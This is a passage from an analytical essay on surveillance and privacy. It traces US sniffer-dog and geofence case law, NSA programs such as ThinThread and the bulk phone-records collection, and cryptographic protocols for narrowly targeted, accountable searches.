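Ben Garfinkel, who later co-wrote the 2020 paper with Trask, used the sniffer dog as an example in a 2018 talk about two trade-offs. The first is between privacy and security, as with the officer and the bag. The second is between accountability and security, because publishing the rules for choosing whom to search helps criminals as well as citizens.

Garfinkel accepted that both trade-offs exist but argued that better methods can make them less severe. With a perfectly accurate dog, the officer learns only whether there is a bomb. The search is also easy to check, because the owner can see that the officer used a dog and can hear whether it barked.

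Garfinkel expected automation to bring similar advantages to other kinds of surveillance. Software can screen data and blur faces before any person looks, as in Drexler's and Bostrom's designs. It can also keep reliable logs, whereas an analyst may leave his own abuses out of the record. Garfinkel mentions "LoveInt", NSA slang for looking up a partner or an ex, which a program is unlikely to do unprompted. Auditors can also examine one program more easily than thousands of officers, and they can measure its error rate, while nobody has comparable figures for an individual officer's hunches.

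Cryptography could reduce the need to collect data. Suppose the same person robs three banks, and the police want to know who made calls near all three. Traditionally they would collect the records of every phone near each bank, which could cover tens of thousands of people. Garfinkel describes a 2014 protocol that gives the police only the names on all three lists, perhaps one or two. For the accountability problem, he cites work by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, who used zero-knowledge proofs to show that an agency is still following an approved procedure without publishing the procedure's details.

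These advantages depend on the agency giving auditors access. Using one program everywhere also spreads its mistakes, so a biased program wrongs more people than a biased officer on a single beat.

Whether a sniffer dog reduces searches also depends on what the police would have done without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 travellers pass through a station and the dog alerts to 20 bags, which the police then open. If they would otherwise have opened every bag, the dog has spared 980 people a bag search. If they would have opened none, it has led to 20 bag searches and subjected all 1,000 travellers to a new check. The cheaper and less obtrusive a search is, the more likely the police are to use it where they previously did nothing.

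### What American judges made of the dog

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and police usually need a warrant or specific grounds for suspicion before they search. In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that a dog's sniff of luggage in a public place is not a "search". The justices reasoned that the sniff leaves the bag closed and reveals only whether it contains narcotics, and they knew of no other police method so limited. Place still won his case, because agents had held his luggage for 90 minutes. Justice Brennan objected that the Court did not need to rule on dog sniffs, since the delay was enough to decide the case.

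The ruling had far wider effects after the U.S. Supreme Court's *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005). A state trooper had stopped Roy Caballes for driving 71 miles per hour in a 65 zone. While the trooper wrote a warning ticket, a colleague walked a dog around the car. The dog alerted at the trunk, where the officers found marijuana, and Caballes received a 12-year sentence.

The justices assumed that the police had no prior reason to suspect drugs, and they approved the sniff by six votes to two. The majority wrote that nobody has a legitimate interest in possessing contraband, so a method that reveals only contraband "compromises no legitimate privacy interest". They distinguished the sniff from pointing a thermal camera at a house, which the Court had ruled a search in 2001 because the camera could also reveal intimate facts about lawful activity, such as when somebody takes a bath.

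Justice Souter dissented, calling the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction". He cited a study in which dogs gave false positives between 12.5 and 60 per cent of the time, depending on the length of the search. He added that as much as 80 per cent of the banknotes in circulation may carry drug residue. Once a dog alerts, the police open the trunk and see whatever is in it, including private papers. Souter therefore regarded the sniff as the first step of an ordinary search.

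The law professor Michael Dorf replied, in FindLaw's *The Supreme Court Upholds Suspicionless Dog Sniffs*, that a dog's mistakes have no bearing on whether a sniff is a search. He is right that a mistaken alert discloses nothing private by itself, but an alert usually leads to a search. In 2013, according to ABA Journal's *Drug dog sniff outside home is search, SCOTUS says*, the justices ruled unanimously in *Florida v. Harris* that a dog's alert had given an officer probable cause to search a truck. The dog's error rate therefore determines how many innocent people are searched after a sniff.

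Even the dissenters in *Caballes* did not rule out searches meant to prevent mass killing. Justice Ginsburg feared that the ruling would allow drug sweeps of parked cars, but she thought that sniffing for explosives "would be an entirely different matter". Justice Souter reserved judgment on searches for explosives and for chemical or biological weapons, because he thought that reasonableness depends partly on "demonstrated risk".

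Later rulings set some limits. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), police with an unverified tip had brought a dog to a man's front porch. The dog signaled that it smelled marijuana, and the police used the alert to get a warrant. The justices held, by five votes to four, that using the dog on the porch was a search. The majority relied on property rights, reasoning that visitors have implied permission to walk up and knock, but not to explore the porch with a trained dog. It declined to decide whether the sniff had also invaded the man's privacy. Justice Kagan, joined by two colleagues, thought it had, and compared the dog to a stranger on the porch with very powerful binoculars.

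In *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), an officer finished dealing with a motorist, then made him wait for a second officer before walking a dog around the car. The delay was seven or eight minutes, according to the UNC School of Government (2015). The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that police may not prolong a stop for a dog sniff without reasonable suspicion (SCOTUSblog, *Rodriguez v. United States*, 2015).

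### How often the dogs are wrong

Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, tested 18 teams of dogs and handlers trained to find drugs, explosives or both. Each team did eight short searches, 144 in all. The researchers had placed no drugs or explosives anywhere, so every alert was a mistake. In two of the four test conditions, they falsely told the handlers that a piece of paper marked the location of a scent. In two conditions, including one of those with the paper, they hid food or toys to tempt the dogs.

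The handlers reported 225 alerts, or about 1.6 per search. The average number of alerts did not differ between conditions, but when there was a paper marker, the handlers reported more alerts at the marker than elsewhere. The paper, which meant something only to the humans, influenced the location of alerts more than the food and toys did.

The study cannot distinguish dogs that responded to their handlers from handlers who saw what they expected to see, because the handlers themselves called the alerts. The figure of 225 is also not a fair estimate of everyday errors, since an officer at a station doesn't normally have a scientist telling him where the drugs are. But he may suspect a driver because of their accent or skin colour. If that suspicion can influence the alert, his prejudice becomes legal grounds for a search, and the "one fact" that the search reveals is partly his own opinion.

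In 2006 the Ombudsman of New South Wales, an Australian state watchdog, reviewed police records from two years of using drug dogs on people in public places. The dogs had picked out more than 10,000 people, and police found drugs in 26 per cent of the searches that followed, mostly small amounts of cannabis. Only about one alert in 500 led to a successful prosecution for supplying drugs. The dogs were used mainly to catch dealers, and the Ombudsman concluded that they were ineffective at this.

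According to Reason's *Four-Legged Warrants*, a *Chicago Tribune* investigation found that 44 per cent of the vehicles that dogs alerted to in the Chicago suburbs between 2007 and 2009 contained drugs or drug paraphernalia. The dogs' defenders said that some of the other cars might once have contained drugs. That may well be true, but it is a problem for the Supreme Court's theory, because a dog that reacts to what a passenger smoked last week is not revealing contraband.

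Both shares would be much lower for equally accurate bomb dogs, because far fewer people carry bombs than cannabis. The records also don't show what the dogs missed, since police rarely search people the dogs ignore.

Misses matter most when the aim is to prevent an attack. *Canine Olfaction*, a scientific review, describes an experiment with dogs trained to detect potassium chlorate, an ingredient of some explosives. When tested on four explosive mixtures that contained it, 87 per cent of the dogs failed to signal at least one. Dogs trained on mixtures tend to do better. The dogs in the experiment had learned too narrow a definition of the target, and software trained on only a few examples of a weapon could do the same.

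Results also vary with the handler. *You Are Not My Handler!* compared how nine dogs performed with two different handlers. The dogs found fewer targets with the second handler, and three found none. In *Insights from the field*, a more recent set of interviews, one handler contrasted dogs with a firearm, which fires the same way for whoever holds it. Handlers also said they have to interpret a dog's response, which can be subtle or ambiguous. This weakens Garfinkel's claim that the search is easy to check. Franky signalled through changes in behaviour that his handler could recognize, but a homeowner watching from the window would have seen only a dog sitting down.

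### From dogs to software

Unlike a dog, software doesn't respond to its operator's facial expressions. The Supreme Court later restricted where police may take a dog and how long they may make someone wait for it, but did not overturn the idea that a search revealing only contraband invades no legitimate privacy. A program that scans files on a company's server avoids both restrictions because it doesn't require police to stand on a porch or delay a motorist. Ric Simmons (2005), in *The Two Unanswered Questions of Illinois v. Caballes*, called such methods "binary searches" and asked how accurate they must be to qualify and what would prevent the police from using them everywhere.

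In *Cyberspace, general searches, and digital contraband* (1996), Michael Adler imagined a government program that scanned hundreds of millions of files on private computers and reported only the illegal ones. He called this a "perfect search". He argued that the Fourth Amendment would have protected people strongly against it under the property-based reading that prevailed until the late 1960s, but he expected weak protection under the balancing test that judges have used since.

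Lawrence Lessig (2006), in *Code v2*, imagines a more precise search. The FBI releases a "worm", a program that spreads from computer to computer, to look for one classified document that is illegal to possess. The worm scans each disk, reports to the FBI if it finds the document, and otherwise erases itself. It doesn't slow the computer down, and the owner never knows it was there.

In one way, the worm's search is what the Fourth Amendment was meant to stop. British kings had issued general warrants that let officers ransack homes without suspecting anyone in particular. But those officers broke down doors and read private letters, and the worm does neither. Lessig says the amendment's framers never had to choose between forbidding searches without suspicion and forbidding burdensome ones, because in 1791 every general search was both. He calls this a "latent ambiguity" and thinks people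 today must make that choice.

Richard Salgado's *Fourth Amendment Search and the Power of the Hash* (2005) argued that hash matching, which investigators already used, resembles the dog sniff in *Caballes*. An investigator hashes the files on a disk, compares the resulting fingerprints with a list of those of known images of child abuse, and learns only which files match. With a good hash function, two different files practically never share a fingerprint, so the method is far more accurate than any dog if the list is correct. But matching against a list cannot detect a new plot. Matching files on people's own phones raises further problems.

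A drug dog is safer than the hash list in one respect, because it is harder to repurpose. Retraining the dog to find banned books would take months and probably fail, whereas an official can add a book's fingerprint to the list in seconds. The dog's training therefore serves as a crude form of flow governance.

How far the law would allow such scans depends partly on when a search begins. The law professor Orin Kerr has argued that it begins only when a person sees the results. In *Searches and Seizures in a Networked World*, Jonathan Zittrain found this rule harmless when police copy one suspect's hard drive but dangerous on a network, because a government could record everybody's communications and face no constitutional barrier until an official looked at them.

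### Whether an unseen scan wrongs anyone

On one view, a woman loses no privacy if a program reads all her email, finds nothing, tells nobody and keeps no copy. The judge Richard Posner argued in 2005 that sifting by computer does not invade privacy, because a computer is not a sentient being, and that it keeps most private data away from intelligence officers. The philosopher Kevin Macnish reached a similar conclusion in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2018). He imagines leaving his diary in a café and coming back to find a stranger holding it, unopened. He had lost control of the diary, but he would be relieved to learn that nobody had read it, which suggests that he had not lost his privacy.

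Spam filters read people's email all day and hardly anyone feels spied on, which gives this view some support. Under this view, every false alarm that leads a person to open the email is also wrong, so a scan as error-prone as the New South Wales dogs would fall far short of this standard.

One reply is that the search itself offends dignity, however little it finds. Lessig treats this as a fair reading of the Fourth Amendment. The argument is more persuasive for a bedroom than for an airport, where everyone goes through the same scanner and few people take it as an accusation. Defenders of the exposure view can answer that a search usually feels insulting because of the officer who carries it out.

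Adler's objection is harder to answer. He suggests that the old limits on searching gave people enough privacy to resist the state's demands. Lessig argued similarly in *Reading the Constitution in Cyberspace* that people's security against the state had always rested on technical obstacles as well as legal ones. A perfect search removes the technical obstacles, so people's security then depends on whether the laws are just. From 1873, for example, American federal law banned contraceptives and information about them from the mail. A perfect scan of the mail in 1900 would have revealed "only contraband", but it would have harmed many women. The objection is much weaker when the target is a nerve agent, because hardly anyone needs the freedom to make one in secret.

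Another argument concerns the operator's power to change what the scan looks for. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel whenever he liked. Someone whose email passes the scan today is in a similar position if the operator can search for something else tomorrow. Lessig considers a version of his worm that runs only with a judge's warrant, but notes that every computer would still have to be built "worm-ready", so the warrant would limit individual searches while leaving a way into everyone's machine.

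Pettit objects to power only when the people subject to it cannot control it, so this argument gives designers a goal. If the operator cannot change the target without the consent of a court and an opposition party, and both are really independent, much of the domination disappears. The scan would have to be public, though, because people cannot contest a search they don't know exists. Lessig points out that his secret worm spares the people it searches the anxiety of a dog sniff, but it also gives them no warning, whereas Garfinkel valued the fact that a bag's owner can see the dog coming.

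Macnish seems right that the scan does the woman little harm that night if nobody reads her email. But the argument from power better explains why she might reasonably vote against installing the scanner, even if she trusted the first people to run it.

### Whether people censor themselves

A scan that nobody reads could still do harm if people who know about it become afraid to read or speak freely. The best evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of the NSA's surveillance. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban. After the leaks, visits fell by 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the method of comparison, and the trend, which had been rising, turned downward.

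News can change people's curiosity as well as their fears, and the Boston Marathon bombing that April may have inflated the earlier numbers. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* partly addresses this problem by comparing sensitive and harmless topics over the same period. Marthews and Tucker asked people to rate how likely each of 282 search terms was to get them into trouble, then examined Google searches for those terms in 11 countries. Searches for the terms that people thought might interest the US government fell by a few per cent. This effect is much smaller than Penney's and probably more reliable.

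Elizabeth Stoycheff tested the effect on speech in *Under Surveillance* (2016). She reminded some participants that the NSA monitors the internet, then showed them a fictional Facebook post about American air strikes. The reminder made some people, chiefly those who considered the surveillance justified, less willing to voice opinions they believed were unpopular. This is weaker evidence than the search data because she measured what people said they would do, and the effect appeared only in part of her sample.

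The people in these studies were reacting to an agency whose analysts could read what it collected. None of them faced a scan that reported only one narrowly defined danger. Such a scan might frighten people less if they believed it reported nothing else, but much would depend on how clearly the danger was defined. A traveller who knows she has packed no explosives can walk past a sniffer dog without worrying. But a student who wants to read about the chemistry of explosives, which is lawful, cannot know whether a classifier will flag it, and may read about something else instead.

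## American intelligence databases and the privacy layers they did without

In the late 1990s the NSA built a prototype that hid Americans' identities from the agency's analysts. After the attacks of September 2001, it began collecting Americans' phone records without that protection. The Pentagon soon started a much larger data-mining program that included privacy research, but the data mining continued after the privacy research ended. Cryptographers have since built and timed searches of phone records that would expose few people other than those the police are looking for, but the agencies still don't use them.

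### ThinThread

A small NSA team under the mathematician Bill Binney built ThinThread to find meaningful connections in an enormous flow of phone and internet traffic. According to the Baltimore Sun's *NSA rejected system that sifted phone data legally* (May 2006), the software encrypted US phone numbers, then looked for relationships between the callers while the numbers stayed masked. An automated auditing system monitored how analysts used the data, and analysts could ask to decrypt a record only after finding evidence of a threat.

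The masks were meant to solve a legal problem. emptywheel's *NSA Twice Chose to Forgo Privacy Protections in Domestic Data Mining Programs* (2011) quotes a profile by the journalist Jane Mayer, in which a former intelligence expert calls the pilot tests "nearly perfect" but says that ThinThread picked up more Americans than other systems did. Monitoring Americans required a warrant, which required a known suspect. Binney therefore designed the software to look for suspicious patterns first and to reveal identities only after a court had issued a warrant.

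These masks protect people less than they seem to. The software has to give each number the same mask every time so that it can follow chains of calls. An analyst who already knew when someone made a few calls could use those times to find that person's masked number and then see the rest of their calls.

The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *ST-09-0002 Working Draft* (2009) describes a 1999 proposal to trace calls through US numbers to their foreign contacts while masking the US numbers, even from analysts. The passage doesn't name ThinThread, but the idea is the same. In December 1999 the Justice Department replied that even with the masking, this was electronic surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law on spying inside the United States, so the NSA could not do it to Americans whom the FISA court had not approved as targets.

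NSA staff revived the proposal after the September 2001 attacks. But on 4 October, President Bush secretly authorized the agency to collect phone and internet records without court orders, and his authorization did not require anyone to hide identities. Intelligence officials told the *Sun* that the agency then considered the encryption unnecessary and disabled it. Two officials said the feature would have been simple to include, and one of them said it would have taken minutes rather than hours, though a former senior official called it "perhaps more difficult to implement". Diane Roark, who had worked for the House intelligence committee, told Mayer that she asked the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, why he had left the protections out, and that he answered, "We didn't need them. We had the power."

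Most of this history comes from people who had championed ThinThread or fallen out with the NSA. Binney was not cleared for the new program and learned about it from colleagues. Some of these people make much stronger claims. An opinion article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that Hayden stopped ThinThread's development three weeks before the attacks. It also says that the former team believes ThinThread would have kept the hijackers off the planes, a claim nobody can test. According to the article, the NSA spent at least $696 million on a rival system, Trailblazer, and got one failed prototype.

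Official records confirm the dispute but do not settle it. A complaint of fraud and waste prompted the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's audit, *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), and many of the people its auditors interviewed feared reprisals from management. The NSA's director disagreed strongly with the findings. The audit cites a 2002 assessment that advised writing user and technical documentation before deploying ThinThread, so the system may have been less finished than its admirers remember.

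Even if every part of ThinThread had worked, the NSA could have removed its privacy protection without asking anyone else, because the agency ran the database, the encryption and the audit system. In Trask and colleagues' terms, ThinThread had input privacy but no flow governance.

### Total Information Awareness

In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up an office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been Ronald Reagan's national security adviser. The office's main project was Total Information Awareness. Poindexter reasoned that terrorists preparing an attack have to travel, rent rooms, buy materials and talk to each other, and that software might detect this pattern if it could search enough commercial and government records.

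Part of the budget paid for research on a "privacy appliance", led by the computer scientist Teresa Lunt at the Palo Alto Research Center. The appliance would sit between the analyst and the database. If an analyst searched for people who had bought a large amount of fertilizer and rented a truck in the same week, the appliance might first show only that 12 people matched. It might then release more details without names if the analyst could justify the request, and the names if a court agreed. The researchers called this selective revelation. The appliance would also block combinations of queries that indirectly revealed an identity, and log every query in a record that the analyst couldn't alter.

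The public heard more about the database than about the appliance. Early in 2003 Congress restricted the use of the program against Americans, and that autumn it ended funding for Poindexter's office. But a classified annex to the law let some of the tools continue for foreign intelligence. According to emptywheel, which draws on journalist Shane Harris's book *The Watchers*, the government moved most of the program into the NSA and dropped the privacy research. Poindexter regretted this and said the idea had never won much support.

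emptywheel concludes that the Bush administration wanted to make sure that Americans' privacy went unprotected. Indifference would explain the same events. Legislators voted against a surveillance program, and the privacy research was part of it. The agency that inherited the tools had no instruction to continue that research and no legal need for it.

Even an appliance that worked perfectly would not have settled what pattern to search for. In 2008 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists*, a study of data mining and counterterrorism. Its committee concluded that identifying terrorists automatically through data mining was neither feasible nor desirable. Banks can train software to spot stolen credit cards because they see thousands of thefts a day and lose little by questioning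 an honest purchase. Terrorist attacks are rare and differ from one another, so the software has little to learn from, and nearly everyone it flags will be innocent.

The committee was more favorable to searches that begin with a known suspect and look for that person's associates. Its verdict on pattern searches predates modern AI. Current systems can interpret a suspicious purchase in context much better than the software of 2008 could, but they don't supply more examples of past attacks.

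### Catching the bank robbers without the bystanders

Police often have a much clearer target than Poindexter did. In 2010 the FBI was looking for the "High Country Bandits", two men who had robbed a string of rural banks. Surveillance video didn't show their faces, but a witness had seen one of them using a mobile phone. *Privacy in the Dumps* (Lux, 2020) recounts that the FBI obtained four "tower dumps", lists of every phone that connected to a particular cell tower during a particular period. The lists covered about 150,000 numbers, and the only two that stood out belonged to the robbers.

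The method worked, but it also gave the FBI the approximate whereabouts of about 150,000 people who had nothing to do with the robberies. In *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014) designed the search that Garfinkel mentioned in his talk, which reveals only the phones that appear on all the lists. Their follow-up, *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016), made it much faster. Their account of the case has three tower dumps and one matching phone, but the problem is the same.

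Several government agencies must take part, each with its own key. A repository stores the phone numbers under one layer of ElGamal encryption for each agency. ElGamal uses a new random value each time, so the same phone number looks different on each list and nobody can compare the lists directly. The agencies therefore convert the lists, without decrypting them, to a second cipher, Pohlig-Hellman, which always turns the same number into the same result. Pohlig-Hellman is the exponent masking from the earlier example of private set intersection.

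An example with two agencies and arithmetic modulo 23 shows the conversion. ElGamal produces pairs of numbers, so a phone with the number 2 might appear on one list as (2, 3) and on another as (4, 16). The first agency removes its ElGamal layer from both pairs and raises the results to its secret exponent, 3, which gives (8, 16) and (18, 9). These pairs still look unrelated. The second agency removes its own layer, which leaves 8 in both cases, and raises that to its secret exponent, 5. Both entries become 16, revealing the match. Neither agency sees the 2, because the first agency's exponent already masks it when the second agency removes the last ElGamal layer.

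At this point the agencies can count the matches but can't read them. If there are far more than they expected, any one agency can stop the search by deleting its temporary key. Otherwise they decrypt the matches together and leave all the other numbers encrypted, which would be 149,999 numbers in a case with 150,000 phones and one match.

The 2014 version took 116 minutes to process 150,000 entries on three computers. The 2016 version took 10.5 minutes by working on many entries at once. Either would be fast enough for an investigation that lasts days.

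Segal and colleagues suggest using three agencies, one from each branch of government. If all three collude, they can decrypt the entire repository. The protocol would work just as well for finding people who had attended three protests, and only an agency that refused to take part could prevent that. The search also needs a series of events to compare, so it can be used to find a bank robber on his fourth robbery but not someone planning a first and only attack.

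### Following a suspect's contacts

The 2016 paper adds a second kind of search, contact chaining, which starts with a suspect's phone and finds the people he has called, the people they have called, and so on. If each person has 30 contacts, a three-step search reaches about 27,000 people. One call to a popular pizza restaurant can add all its other customers to the results.

The warrant keeps this under control by fixing the suspect's number, the number of steps, and how many contacts a phone can have before the search stops following its calls. With a limit of 100, the pizza restaurant would appear in the results but its customers would not, unless they were linked to the suspect in some other way.

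The agencies begin by sending the suspect's number, encrypted, to his phone company. The company decrypts it and returns the same number encrypted under all the agencies' keys, which goes into the results. It also returns a list of his contacts, each encrypted so that only the contact's own phone company can read it. The agencies can't read these entries, but they forward them to the right companies, which reply in the same way. This continues until the search has gone the permitted number of steps. A company ignores any request without every agency's digital signature.

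The agencies hold a long encrypted list that they cannot read. They can then compare it with another encrypted list, such as a second suspect's contacts or the phones near a crime scene, and decrypt only the numbers that appear on both. Each company learns which of its own customers the search has reached, so it can help to check how often the government uses this power. In the basic version, the agencies also learn which company serves each encrypted number. A second version hides this by having the companies reply through an anonymous channel.

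Segal and colleagues tested the basic version with three simulated agencies and four simulated phone companies, using the connections among 1.6 million members of a Slovak social network. A search that returned 937 encrypted numbers took 7 seconds, one that returned 27,338 took under two minutes, and one that returned 149,535 took a little over ten minutes.

All this assumes that the participants follow the protocol, even if they are curious about the data. A dishonest agent could alter a company's reply to incriminate someone. Segal and colleagues think zero-knowledge proofs could prevent this, but they left that for later work. The ciphers also need replacing, because a large quantum computer would break both ElGamal and the RSA encryption that the phone companies use. The replacements would have to let the agencies remove their encryption layers in any order, which ordinary post-quantum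 encryption does not allow.

### The NSA's phone-records program

The NSA was already doing contact chaining on a national scale, without the encryption. *On the Bulk Collection of Tangible Things* (Kris, 2014) recounts that the *Guardian* published a secret FISA court order to a phone company on 5 June 2013, and that the government then confirmed it had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The records included the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years.

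The protection consisted of rules. Analysts were supposed to search from a number only if they had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was linked to terrorism, and they could then follow its contacts out three steps. But the NSA also checked incoming records against an alert list every day, and in early 2009 it admitted to the court that most numbers on the list had never met that standard. Only 1,935 of 17,835 had, or 11 per cent, the figure emptywheel highlighted when the government released the documents. In its review, the NSA (2013) explained that an unapproved number did not trigger a search of the full archive. Still, the court had believed for more than two years that the NSA was using only approved numbers. Under the 2016 design, the phone companies would have ignored any request the other agencies hadn't signed, so the NSA could not have run such a check by itself.

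Encryption would not have made the program useful. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified files, reported that it had found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, helped to uncover an unknown plot, or helped to disrupt an attack. The program had helped to identify one unknown suspect, who had sent money to a Somali militant group, but the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. Officials argued that the records let them quickly rule out American links to foreign plots. The board accepted that this had some value but did not think it justified keeping everyone's records. Three of its five members considered the program illegal.

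The board's figures also show that a private version would have been practical. In 2012 the NSA searched from about 300 phone numbers. The board estimated that if each person had 75 contacts, one three-step search would reach some 420,000 numbers, so 300 searches would reach about 126 million. At the speed of the 2016 test, 197 numbers a second, encrypting a year's results would take about a week on a handful of servers.

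In 2015 Congress left the records with the phone companies and allowed the NSA to obtain them only for approved targets and contacts up to two steps away. That divided the authority but barely limited how many records the NSA received. In 2017 the agency received 534 million records, including duplicates, from orders covering 40 targets. The next year it found that companies had sent records it had no right to, and it deleted three years' worth because it could not separate those from the records it was allowed to have. It stopped the program in 2019. The oversight board later reported that this version had cost $100 million and led to 15 intelligence reports, only two of which contained information the FBI did not already have.

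### Making secret searches accountable

Even when bystanders' data is hidden, the public may not know how often the government searches or whether it obeys the courts. American judges routinely seal orders for electronic surveillance so that suspects don't find out. One of those judges, Stephen Smith, estimated that federal courts issued about 30,000 secret orders in 2006. Many stay sealed long after the investigation ends.

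In 2014 the computer scientists Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and Dan Boneh designed a system for investigations in which the police already know whose records they want. Companies encrypt each record under a label, such as a customer's number and a date. An investigator with a court order must get the keys from separate keyholders, and can get them only for the labels the order covers. Unlike ThinThread, the system has an outside auditor, who can later check that the keys match the orders.

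Jonathan Frankle, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues went further in 2018 with *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*. In their design, a judge who signs a secret order posts a cryptographic commitment to it on a public ledger. The commitment hides the order's contents but prevents anyone from changing them later. The investigators and the company that holds the data post commitments of their own. Zero-knowledge proofs can then show, for example, that the company handed over no more than the judge allowed. Judges can also use secure multi-party computation to publish totals, such as the number of orders for a particular crime, without revealing any single case.

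The ledger would expose a judge who forgot to unseal an order on time, or an agency whose records didn't match the court's. But a program that bypassed the courts, as the NSA's did in 2001, would show up only if a company that received its demands reported them.

In 2021, Matthew Green, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Gijs Van Laer considered the harder case of encrypted messages, asking whether a government could have a way to read them that would always leave a public trace when used. They found that known tools could achieve this for messages sent after a warrant takes effect. Investigators who had just discovered a plot would also badly want earlier messages, but including those appears to require extractable witness encryption, an extremely powerful kind of cipher that nobody knows how to build in practical form. Either system would create a new way into everyone's messages, and the researchers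 did not recommend building one.

### Location searches after Chatrie

American courts have recently made it harder for the police to collect location data from everyone near a crime. In 2018, *Carpenter v. United States* established that police conduct a Fourth Amendment search when they obtain days or months of a suspect's location records from a phone company, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The justices did not decide whether tower dumps or requests for shorter periods are also searches.

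The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned a robbery at a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police had a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to search its users' location histories in three stages. Google first produced anonymous data on every phone within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. The police narrowed the list, and Google supplied two hours of movements for the remaining phones, including movements outside the area. After narrowing the list again, the police received three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

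The procedure is a rough form of selective revelation. It protects people less than it appears to, because two hours of someone's movements can reveal where they live and therefore who they are. It also let the police choose whom to pursue at each stage. The intersection protocol could not have replaced it, because with only one robbery there was no second list to compare.

On 29 June 2026 the justices ruled six to three that obtaining this data was a search, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Google's service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, and could estimate which floor it was on. The majority rejected the government's argument that a short period did not count, and did not accept that people give up their privacy by letting Google store their movements. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy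 Protection for Electronic Records* notes that the majority left lower courts to decide whether the warrant had been specific enough and had shown probable cause. Police therefore need a valid warrant for such data, but the Court did not specify what makes a geofence warrant valid.

The legality of tower dumps remains disputed. In 2025 federal judges in Nevada and Mississippi found them unconstitutional, and the Justice Department appealed the Mississippi decision, according to Court Watch's *Judge Rules Blanket Search of Cell Tower Data Unconstitutional*. A judge in Arizona ruled that year that police didn't need probable cause for dumps covering three and a half hours or less. His reasoning relied heavily on the short period, so it is hard to defend after *Chatrie*. The government can still argue that tower data is much less precise, since it may place a phone only within several square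 miles.

An encrypted search would probably need a warrant too. The Supreme Court exempted sniffer dogs because they reveal only contraband, but this search would reveal that someone had been near three banks, which is legal. Encryption might make a warrant easier to get, since a judge could see that the police would learn only which phones had been at every robbery. No court appears to have decided whether an agency "searches" people when it holds their records in a form it can't read. The Justice Department's 1999 opinion on masked numbers suggests that the government's lawyers once thought this was a search.

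### Why agencies have not adopted the tools

No American police force or intelligence agency has publicly said that it uses any of these protocols in its investigations, but the government has shown interest in the underlying mathematics. *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, a 2017 paper by Feigenbaum and Ford, cites work on encrypted computation at DARPA, which once ran Total Information Awareness, and at its counterpart for intelligence research. The paper also reviews the reasons people gave Feigenbaum and Ford for doubting that agencies would ever use the protocols.

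Cost explains little about why the agencies did without these privacy layers. The computing takes minutes, and the NSA spent far more on Trailblazer and on the last version of its phone-records program. Preparing the data is a bigger expense, because somebody has to format it, encrypt it under several keys and store it with an approved custodian. Agencies might not pay for that to support only one or two kinds of search. Feigenbaum and Ford suggest starting with an operation that agencies use routinely and admit to using, such as comparing tower dumps. Delay is a more serious practical objection. In 2001 the NSA waited four to six weeks on average for surveillance under a FISA order, and at least a day in an emergency. Faster encryption would not shorten the wait, and a system that needed three agencies' consent could lengthen it.

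Secrecy makes it harder for intelligence agencies to adopt the protocols. Feigenbaum and Ford want public laws to set out every procedure for searching innocent people's data, even when the details of a case stay secret. In 2001 the NSA's program was itself secret. The NSA Office of the Inspector General found anecdotal evidence that officials did not ask Congress to amend FISA because they feared a public debate would expose their methods. But the FBI hasn't adopted the protocols either, even though its use of tower dumps is publicly known.

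Each protocol answers one exact question, such as which phones were near all three banks, so these privacy tools don't work for an analyst who is exploring a database for anything odd and cannot state the question beforehand. This limitation would have been a serious problem for Total Information Awareness, but it does not explain why police use unencrypted data for searches they can define precisely.

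The explanation that best fits the evidence is that the NSA had no incentive to keep the masks. ThinThread's designers added them because they believed the law required some protection. The Justice Department then said that masks were not enough, and two years later the president said they weren't needed. EFF, a digital rights group, quotes the *Sun*'s report that bureaucratic infighting also helped end the project, but infighting better explains why the NSA dropped ThinThread than why it left the encryption out of what followed.

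Feigenbaum and Ford hoped in 2017 that courts would change this by throwing out evidence from careless searches, which would lead agencies to ask for tools that judges trusted. *Chatrie* makes that more likely for location data. It makes less difference for contact chaining, because the justices again distinguished location data from the phone numbers people dial, which have much weaker protection. Agencies can also buy location data from commercial brokers and argue that buying it is different from demanding it.

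Some privacy advocates would rather the tools stayed unused. They fear that officials will cite a narrow protocol as proof that mass surveillance in general can be harmless. They also fear "function drag", in which powerful users of an old technology hold back a better one. If the police could search stored location data privately, they would have a stronger case for making companies keep it. According to the website I Am Not The Product, Google instead began moving location histories onto users' own devices in 2023 and stopped answering geofence warrants in 2025. That protects people from every search of Google's records, including a private search that would have found only the robber.

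Even for location data, the penalty for ignoring the tools is still small. The trial judge in Chatrie's case thought the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment, but she let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith.

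## Scanning private messages and photos: Apple's plan and the European proposal

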